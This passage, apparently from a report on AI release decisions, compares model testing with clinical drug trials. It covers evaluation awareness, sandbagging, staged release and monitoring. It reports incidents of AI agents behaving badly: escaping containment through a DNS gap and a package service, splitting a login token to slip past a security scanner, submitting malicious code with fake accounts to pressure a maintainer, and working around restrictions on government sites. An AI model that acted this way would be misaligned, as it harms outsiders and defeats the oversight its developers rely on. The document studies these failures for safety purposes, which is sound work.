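Several tests of the same danger make a false go much less likely. A developer that tests for ten different dangers gets far less protection from the rule, because a model that is dangerous only in biology can correctly pass all the cybersecurity tests. The small improvement in the last column comes from the other tests failing the model by mistake. The additional tests are still necessary, since a danger that no test covers will always go undetected, but they cause more false stops. To keep the overall rate of false stops at 5% with ten tests, each test would have to pass a safe model 99.5% of the time, which takes about 64% more data per test by the usual normal approximation.

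Averaging the scores would reduce false stops, but it would let a good result in cybersecurity offset a bad one in biology. It makes more sense to require a separate pass for each danger and pool evidence only from tests of the same danger.

Pooling is difficult when tests of the same danger disagree, as the two biology trials do. If a developer had required a pass in both, it would have withheld the model or strengthened its safeguards because of the large uplift on the computer tasks. If it had instead relied on the laboratory trial alone because it was more realistic, it would have used a test that would miss a doubling of the odds 64% of the time. A fair compromise would be to give the more realistic trial priority only if the upper end of its confidence interval is below the harm limit. The laboratory trial would not meet this condition if the limit were set to exclude a doubling of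 the odds.

Requiring a model to pass several tests gives less protection when the tests share a source of error, as when two drug trials have the same flaw. If each test has a 5% false-go rate, and 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a common cause, a dangerous model passes two tests of the same danger about 2.1% of the time, compared with 0.25% if the errors were independent. One such cause could be evaluators failing to draw out the model's full ability. Another is a model behaving well whenever it recognises that it is being tested, which more tests of the same kind would not expose.

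## When the model can tell it is being tested

A frontier model may work out from the wording, files or tools in an evaluation that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may then behave better or worse than it would in ordinary use, or show less ability than it has, which is called sandbagging when it is deliberate. A drug cannot recognise a trial. Its effect may be weaker once it is on sale, because ordinary patients are often sicker or forget to take it, but the compound acts on the body as it did in the trial.

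### Three reasons why tests miss a danger

If a developer learns after release that a model has a dangerous ability its tests did not find, the evaluators may have failed to draw it out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that standard evaluations cap the computing power an agent can use, and that raising the cap changes the measured ability. If a model solves 20% of the tasks on one computing budget, 30% on ten times as much and 40% on a hundred times as much, the evaluators have not found a ceiling, because the score was still rising at the largest budget they tested. A score that jumps when a second team tries better prompts suggests the same problem.

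The ability may also have appeared after the test. Ziosi and colleagues say a frontier model's capabilities depend partly on prompting and connected tools, and users can change both after release. If the developer has published the weights, users can also retrain the model. AISI found that filtering the training data of published protein models was an effective safeguard but might not survive further training. Anyone who repeated the original test on the original model would get the same low score, which was correct when the developer obtained it but has since gone out of date.

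A model may also react to the test itself. In that case, its behaviour changes when researchers add or remove signs of a test while keeping the model, tools and task the same. It is hard to tell sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, from a failure by evaluators to draw out its ability. A model that was sandbagging should improve sharply after training on a few examples, by more than so few examples could teach it, but a model that evaluators had prompted badly might improve just as sharply. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, in which one team plants a problem in some models and another team looks for it. The reason may not matter much for a release decision, since the first score was too low in either case.

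### Why more trials do not help

Let q be the chance that a dangerous model behaves well throughout testing because it recognises the test, and let β be the chance that the trials miss the danger when the model behaves as it would in use. The total chance of missing the danger is:

Miss rate = q + (1 − q) × β

If q is 20% and β is 5%, the miss rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 24%. More trials reduce β but not q, so the miss rate cannot fall below 20%.

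The table applies this to a model that fails in 1% of trials when it behaves as it would in use. The last column shows a milder problem, in which the model recognises a random fifth of the trials and behaves well only in those.

| Clean trials required for release | Danger missed, if the model never reacts | Danger missed, if there is a 20% chance that it behaves well throughout | Danger missed, if it recognises a random fifth of trials |
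|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 49.3% | 44.8% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 23.9% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 20.0% | 0.03% |

If the model recognised trials at random, running 373 of them instead of 299 would be enough to bring the miss rate back to 5%. But the trials in a test usually share a format, a set of tools and a style of writing, so a model that recognises one of them will probably recognise most of the others.

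The 20% is an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure for any model. In the earlier example, with even odds beforehand and q at 1%, about a 1% chance of danger remained however many trials came back clean. With q at 20%, that chance is about 17%. A developer that wants to miss no more than 5% of dangerous models must first get q below 5%, because running more trials can't make up for a higher q.

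### How often models recognise a test

The most detailed measurements are of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model now several versions old. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how aware it was of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a record came from a test or from real use. They checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended. They also looked for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming.

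| Source of the record | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench, a private coding test | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

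GPT-5.2 could identify almost every test when asked, but it mentioned being tested far less often when unprompted. How often a model mentions tests is therefore a poor measure of whether it can recognise them. A model that can identify a test when asked may also never consider the question while it works. Evaluators need to know how often recognition changes the model's behaviour, and neither rate measures that directly. The rate of unprompted mentions also depends on how much a model writes down. A model such as GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's, could mention tests less often while recognising just as many.

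Training can make a model reason more often about being tested. Apollo Research found in 2025 that the share of samples in which OpenAI's models reasoned explicitly about being in an evaluation rose after training meant to reduce scheming, from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. Both models also misbehaved less, and Apollo could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement. The rate also rose during a training run that aimed only to make the model more capable, so a developer cannot avoid the problem simply by leaving out safety training.

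The effect on behaviour varies. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered the rate substantially. A test of this kind would mostly produce false stops, but it could produce a false go if the model guesses the purpose correctly.

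Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, seems to behave differently when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described there as very tentative, that gave the model a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who used only the prompt with that line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of almost five.

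A model that recognises a test can also score above its true ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. In a danger test, a score inflated in this way could lead to a false stop.

OpenAI now treats models' ability to detect tests as an ongoing limitation of its testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's evidence into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the auditing uses automated agents to search for misbehaviour. The summary also says that newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal the test.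 The three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to use them together. Monitoring of real use is least affected by test awareness, but it begins only when people are already using the model.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use of a long-running model by the company's own staff revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. Test awareness may not have been the cause, because a model that works for longer also has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

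### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AISI was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Some of the models acted against real people and organisations. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes AISI's count of 19 such cases in 122 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person who maintains the project into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

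Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. AISI's October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined whether this belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with another model simulating its tools' responses, or asked it direct questions.

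With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%). Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. A developer that only asked a model questions would have learned little about how it acts during a difficult task.

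The belief also rested on weak evidence. Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. The belief probably did not drive the attack, because the rate of attacks did not change as evidence against the belief accumulated. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model concludes that its targets are simulated because this justifies what it is already doing. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model that attacks targets it calls simulated would spare people it recognised as real.

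Test awareness complicated the investigation of the newest models. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. A separate evaluation of eight models in 100 simulated scenarios also found greater awareness in newer Anthropic models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

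A made-up example shows why the attack rate alone cannot settle this. Suppose an old model attacks in 40% of runs and never mentions a test. A new one attacks in 10% of runs, mentions a test in 75%, and never attacks when it mentions one. Its attack rate in the remaining 25% is then 40%, the same as the old model's. If that rate were only 5%, better training would be the more likely explanation. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the model may have noticed more than it wrote, and the scenarios in which it mentions a test may differ from the others.

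Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use. Good behaviour in the same circumstances should not be given the same weight. A cautious developer could apply this in its decision rule by counting every failure but discarding clean trials in which the model mentions a test. If it discards 60 of 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.25%. This corrects only for awareness that the model states, so the true bound could be higher.

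### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make a test look like real use by building it from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a way to do this, called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, strips out identifying details, and has the unreleased model rewrite the old model's last reply without seeing it. An automated grader counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. After release, OpenAI applies the same grader to real conversations and compares the result with the forecast from the simulation. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

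The best-known result in the paper by Williams and colleagues is that their method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. That is 12 of 13 comparisons, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to almost 100%. The 13 include only cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They also cover only prohibited content, because OpenAI's older method of testing with difficult prompts had no forecasts for misaligned actions such as deception. The older method got 7 of the 13 right. Across all the categories OpenAI tracked, the newer method was right 84% of the time.

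Forecasts of the rates themselves were off by a median factor of 1.5. In 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the method beat the simple assumption that nothing would change, but it did not do so on the overall measure that the researchers had registered in advance. The largest error was an underestimate, which is the dangerous direction. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was a difference between how the simulation and the live service ran the model, which they have since corrected.

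The method concealed the test much better. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones. However, those replayed conversations were originally GPT-5.2's own. An unreleased model would be continuing a conversation that an older model had begun, and it might notice the difference. Work with tools is harder to replay because the files and websites have since changed. When OpenAI used a second model to simulate the tools in its employees' coding tasks, a judge that had to pick the real version chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original code, past tool responses and similar aids, the judge chose the simulated version 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing.

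If a dangerous model that behaves well in ordinary tests has a 30% chance of also behaving well in a replay, using both lowers the lowest possible miss rate from 20% to 6%. That holds only if the dangerous behaviour appears in ordinary conversations often enough to find. OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and past conversations cannot contain situations that only a more capable model would create. Evaluators still have to construct tests for rare and severe harms, and those tests are the hardest to make look like real use.

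### Blinding and placebos

Medicine has long dealt with subjects who react to being tested, although there the subject is the patient, not the drug. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who is taking the drug and who is taking the placebo. The patients do know they are in a trial, and the attention and hope may well make some of them feel better. This happens in both groups, so the effect largely cancels out when researchers compare them. If 30% improve on the placebo and 45% on the drug, researchers credit the drug with the 15-point difference.

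A release decision usually depends on how often the model will misbehave in use, and there is no comparison group whose rate can be subtracted. Comparing the model with its predecessor helps only if both react equally to the test. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated 46 points less often than Fable 5.1 when the prompt announced a benchmark, but only 23 points less often when it did not. Half of the apparent improvement came from the newer model's stronger reaction to the announcement.

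Some methods from drug trials carry over to model testing. Graders can score answers without knowing which model wrote them, which keeps the graders' expectations from biasing the scores but doesn't prevent the model from answering differently because it expects a test. Researchers sometimes check whether blinding worked by asking patients to guess which treatment they received, and OpenAI did much the same when it asked GPT-5.2 about real and replayed conversations. Running a task with and without announcing a test resembles a placebo control, since only the announcement changes and the difference in results measures the model's reaction to it.

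That comparison misses the effect of any clue that both versions contain. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators, despite the countermeasures in place at the time. If a model had already recognised the test from such clues, adding or removing the announcement might not change its behaviour, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that the model does not react to tests.

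## Releasing in stages and catching a wrong release

A developer whose tests can't fully replicate real use can release the model to a few people first and watch what happens. A drug company accepts a lenient threshold at proof of concept because phase 3 exposes most of its false gos before the drug goes on sale. An AI developer can be equally lenient only if some step between its first tests and general release also exposes most of its false gos.

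### What a stage has to do

A stage can catch an earlier mistake if it meets three conditions. It must limit exposure, so that a dangerous model does little harm before the developer discovers the danger. It must produce evidence that earlier tests could not. The developer must also be able to reverse the decision before the harm grows. Phase 3 meets these conditions reasonably well, since a few thousand patients take the drug, researchers measure the outcome that matters to patients, and the company can end the trial.

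The first two conditions pull against each other, because a small stage reveals only common failures. If a stage passes without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the average number that could follow in the next one:

Possible failures in the next stage = 3 × (sessions in the next stage) / (sessions in this stage)

Say a company's staff use a model for 100,000 sessions with no serious failure, and the public will use it for 100 million sessions a day. The clean result still allows 3,000 failures on the first day. An intermediate stage of 10 million clean sessions would cut that to 30. If the model were bad enough to cause the 3,000, its first failure would come on average after about 33,000 sessions of the intermediate stage, and the developer could stop there. (All of this assumes independent sessions and someone who notices every failure.)

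The stages now in use compare roughly as follows:

| Stage | Limits exposure? | Yields new evidence? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained research | Yes, while the containment holds | On ability, and on behaviour in artificial tasks | Yes, except for effects outside the containment |
| Staff use | Few users, but wide access to company systems | Yes, from real work | Mostly |
| Selected outside users | Yes, if vetting works | Yes, but little about attackers | Access yes, anything already leaked no |
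| General release on the developer's computers | No | Yes, including attacks and rare failures | Future use yes, past harm no |
| Published weights | No | Only what outsiders choose to report | No |

### Contained research

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the scheme in detail. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm.

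OpenAI now cuts its whole frontier training cluster off from the live internet, restricts what each model can reach, and runs the work in virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computers. It also has teams of its strongest models attack these barriers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the attacking agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between supposedly isolated tasks. It is better to find these gaps deliberately than by accident, but they also show how hard the first condition is to meet with a model this capable.

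OpenAI had an accident of that kind on 20 September 2026. During a search task, an agent in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and that the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

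OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and blocked the route in two independent layers. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that ChatGPT and the public programming interface kept running. OpenAI chose not to resume the training run in question and planned a new one with more work on alignment. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

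OpenAI had also paused earlier, in August, when it suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trial and scoring, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. TechSpot reports that the company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller ones. Doing a small run before a large one is somewhat like a proof-of-concept trial, except that some abilities may appear only at the larger scale.

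Research jobs now go through a central system that OpenAI describes in *Control Room*. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and does so automatically if the system breaks down. The halt acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher has not built in an off switch. In the September incident, ordering a halt as soon as a person saw the alert would have ended the run in under 19 minutes instead of about two and three-quarter hours. But the 35 seconds start only when a person orders a halt or an automatic rule triggers one, so behaviour that the monitor misses can continue.

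### Harm before any release

The stricter containment followed an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity test. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to 日本時事新聞, the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they wrote files to an internal service for storing software packages and used it as a message board. The service also gave them a way onto the internet. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began its security response the next day.

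OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full ability. This makes any escape more dangerous, because the developer has removed one barrier and is relying on the others.

Anthropic has had similar trouble. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems, according to 北京商报. A testing partner had misconfigured the network isolation. Two of the affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. If each incident was a single run, about one run in 47,000 reached a real system, and checking 1,000 random runs would have had only a 2% chance of finding one.

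In October, Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reports in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that the police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

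The comparison with drugs fails here, and more careful staging after training cannot fix that. TGN1412 injured people who had agreed to take part in a trial, while Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had no part in the tests that affected them. A drug in a laboratory freezer harms nobody, so a company can treat the first human dose as the first exposure. For an AI agent with tools, the first exposure may come in training, so the developer needs a harm limit for training as well as for release.

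### What staff use reveals

In OpenAI's second stage, employees use the model for their actual work. It may have access to the internet and to the company's internal messages, source code and computing systems, and OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Before this stage, the model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it, including replays of past coding work. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment gate before wider internal use of Astra.

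The best evidence that this stage adds something comes from the long-running model whose failures OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. In one case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when needed. Each step could have looked acceptable on its own, so a test that scored single actions would probably have missed the pattern. People came across it when they gave the model hours of real work.

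OpenAI paused access, built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, and then replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only low-severity cases. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind. Several weeks of renewed use without a serious breach are a better test, because renewed use could produce failures nobody had planned for.

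An incident with the same model also showed the limits of reversing a decision. OpenAI had told it to post the results of a public programming contest only on the company's internal message system. The contest's instructions were to submit publicly, and the model spent an hour finding a gap in its containment so that it could. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, a faster way to train a small language model, and built on it. Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model, also built on it in an entry that credited OpenAI's. This method hurt nobody, but a working method of attack would have spread just as easily.

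### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

The clearest case of a restricted release is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them. The organisations were to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own products. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that access later grew to several hundred organisations concerned with infrastructure.

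On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted release, Anthropic put a related model, Claude Fable 5, on general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had earlier considered existing safeguards insufficient for a model of this class. The main visible change was in the safeguards. *Behold Mythos!* reports that classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, or copying the model by training another on its answers. Anthropic sends flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

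VKTR, a trade publication, reports that the safeguards are triggered in less than 5% of sessions. If the figure were 5% and one session in 10,000 were hostile, at least 499 of every 500 flagged sessions would be harmless. Users whose requests are flagged still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so a false alarm does little harm and Anthropic can flag generously. Refusing all of those requests would annoy many users. The developer faces the same trade-off between the two errors as in a release decision, but with every request.

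It is harder to establish what Anthropic learned in the nine weeks. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. These findings concern the model's capabilities. The developer learns much less from vetted partners about whether the safeguards will stop an attacker, because partners who want to protect their own products have no reason to attack the safeguards. As a test of safeguards, the stage resembles a drug trial in healthy volunteers, who do not have the disease the drug is meant to treat.

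Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, welcomed the restricted release because it gave the software industry time to prepare. If defenders fix the flaws that a model can find, the next model of its kind does less harm when it reaches the public. Drug trials have no such benefit, since phase 2 does not make the patients in phase 3 any less vulnerable to a bad drug. It is uncertain how far the preparation got, because nine weeks is a short time for software makers to write the fixes and for users to install them.

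The model released to the public, Fable 5, was also not the one the first partners had tried. They had used Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said in April it did not plan to release generally. The evidence from that restricted stage therefore applied to Fable 5 only as far as the two models were alike. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept for approved organisations. In a test by AISI in late July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project. Some safety filters were off, so the test does not show that Fable 5 would have done the same in ordinary use. Still, it was one of the most serious findings about the underlying model, and it came about seven weeks after the public had started using Fable 5.

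### Weights that cannot be recalled

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. It published the model's weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot could have withdrawn the model in the 12 days between. After that, it could shut down its own service but could not withdraw the copies others had downloaded.

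The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, a precaution that every copy of the model has at first. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Someone with a copy can also try to train the missing knowledge back in, and Moonshot would have no way of knowing.

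A rough calculation shows how much being able to withdraw a model matters. Suppose a flaw leads to ten harmful uses a day. If the developer runs the model itself and withdraws it after ten days, there are 100 harmful uses. If the developer has published the weights and people keep using copies at the same rate for two years, there are 7,300, or 73 times as many. If a false go was ten times as bad as a false stop when the developer could withdraw the model, it is 730 times as bad with published weights. By the cost formula, the developer then needs to be 99.9% confident that the model is safe, instead of 91%.

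That does not rule out publishing weights. Lehane argues that open models can help with cybersecurity and serve users who need to run a model locally, and that most compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. A model that adds little to what attackers already have could reasonably meet even the stricter standard. But Lehane also expects open models to get closer to today's frontier and spread widely, which would make that argument harder to rely on.

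### Errors that pass through every stage

As with drug trials that share a flaw, a developer cannot multiply the error rates of successive stages if the stages share a blind spot. A second review of the same test scores, for example, adds almost nothing. OpenAI's stages share several features that could produce a blind spot. The classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons run in the same configuration for staff as for the public, so a request that gets past them at one stage will probably get past them at the next. Monitoring is a main defence during both research and staff use, and a model that reveals little in its written reasoning is harder to monitor in either.

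Having staff use the model for real work reduces the overlap, as happened with the long-running model. Outside testers may reduce it further if they choose their own methods. A developer could estimate how much each stage contributes by recording which stage caught each serious failure and which earlier stages missed it. If staff use uncovers ten failures and eight were already visible in earlier test records, staff use is mostly making up for careless reading of those records. If none were visible, it provides evidence that the tests can't. The estimate would leave out any failures that every stage missed.

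### Watching a model after release

After general release, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor it far more closely than a regulator can monitor a drug, because it can check every session instead of waiting for reports. 日本時事新聞 describes how OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misbehaviour by the model and for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or copying the model. The reviewers can connect information from several accounts, which a filter on single requests cannot do.

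The developer usually sees only the conversation, not what the user does afterwards. Someone who asks about a software flaw may go on to fix it or exploit it, and the conversation can look the same in either case. A doctor, by contrast, sees that a patient is ill but may not know whether a drug caused the illness. Drug regulators can compare reported illnesses with the usual rate in the population, but there is hardly any such baseline for AI-assisted attacks.

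The rarity of misuse also means that most alarms are false. Suppose 100 of 100 million daily sessions are seriously harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise about 100,000 alarms, of which only 90 would be genuine. If a second reviewer keeps 90% of the genuine alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 1,080 remain, including 81 genuine ones. People could examine that many, but the two steps together would miss 19 harmful sessions a day.

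Developers notice some problems much sooner than others. OpenAI's monitors caught the September escape within 15 minutes. TechSpot also reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June, and that the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records. For the people affected, the delay that matters is the whole time until someone tells them, and shutting a model down quickly shortens only the last part of it.

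### Should AI releases run like clinical phases?

Some researchers want to make stages of this kind a formal requirement. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed FDA-style oversight for general-purpose AI models, with approval gates and the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI has adopted part of this approach through its own reviews. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company would like these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls that an aspiration for now.

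A phased release could treat contained research and staff use as phase 1, a few hundred vetted users as phase 2, and a much larger group under close monitoring as phase 3. General release would follow, with continued surveillance as phase 4. Before each phase, the developer would state how many sessions the phase needs and how many failures would stop it. This would prevent a developer from skipping a phase because a rival had just released something.

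An AI trial can gather data much faster than a phase 3 drug trial, which lasts one to four years because diseases progress slowly. Speed matters because Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to a public model of the same class in nine weeks. If 10,000 users have 30 sessions a day each, they produce three million sessions in ten days. If there were no failures and the sessions were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in a million. But the sessions are not independent, and the most cautious assumption, which counts each user as a single trial, gives a bound of 3 in 10,000. Recruiting more users would therefore help more than running the trial longer, except with harms that take months to develop.

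The objection about attackers is harder to answer. Patients volunteer for drug trials, but criminals will not volunteer to show a developer how they would misuse a model. Hired testers can imitate them, but with less time and perhaps less skill. Staff use and vetted access can catch failures that turn up in ordinary work, which justifies a lenient early threshold for those failures. A rare attack by a determined opponent may not get its first real test until general release, which exposes everyone at once. The threshold for that danger therefore has to be strict before the staged release begins.

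Testing in phases also depends on the product staying the same. A company that changes a molecule after phase 2 has a new drug and expects to repeat much of the testing. AI developers change their models and safeguards constantly, often for good reasons, and sending them back to phase 1 after every change would discourage them from fixing the problems they find. A more workable rule would let developers tighten safeguards within a phase but require them to repeat the phase whenever they retrain the model.

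## Who sets the threshold and who can refuse

A developer that has to repeat a phase whenever it retrains a model will be tempted to skip the phase when a rival is about to release something. Drug companies feel the same pressure, but they make only the first of the two main decisions, which is whether to continue after proof of concept. If they are wrong, they mostly lose their own money. Years later, a regulator decides whether they may sell the drug. The developer of a frontier model usually makes both decisions, relying largely on tests it runs itself. Lehane acknowledges on OpenAI's behalf that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for these risks.

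### What keeps a threshold honest in a drug trial

Before an American drug company gives a new drug to anyone, it must send its plan to the FDA and wait 30 days, and the agency can put the trial on hold. An ethics board must also approve the trial. The protocol states the main outcome, the number of patients and the method of analysis before any results exist, so the company cannot switch to a more flattering outcome later without leaving a record.

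Many larger trials also have a data monitoring committee, made up of doctors and statisticians with no financial stake in the drug. The committee sees each group's results while the trial is running, but the company's staff do not. It can recommend stopping the trial if the drug seems to be harming patients. Keeping interim results from the company also protects the trial's error rates. If a company tested a useless drug at the 5% level after each fifth of the patients, and stopped at the first significant result, its chance of a false positive would be about 14% rather than 5%.

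After the trials, FDA reviewers can reanalyse the patient data, and the agency can refuse approval. The company is free to choose a lenient threshold at proof of concept because the FDA makes the final decision.

### Safety cases

The closest AI counterpart to a trial protocol is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting, and requires that the argument be able to withstand challenge. The developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

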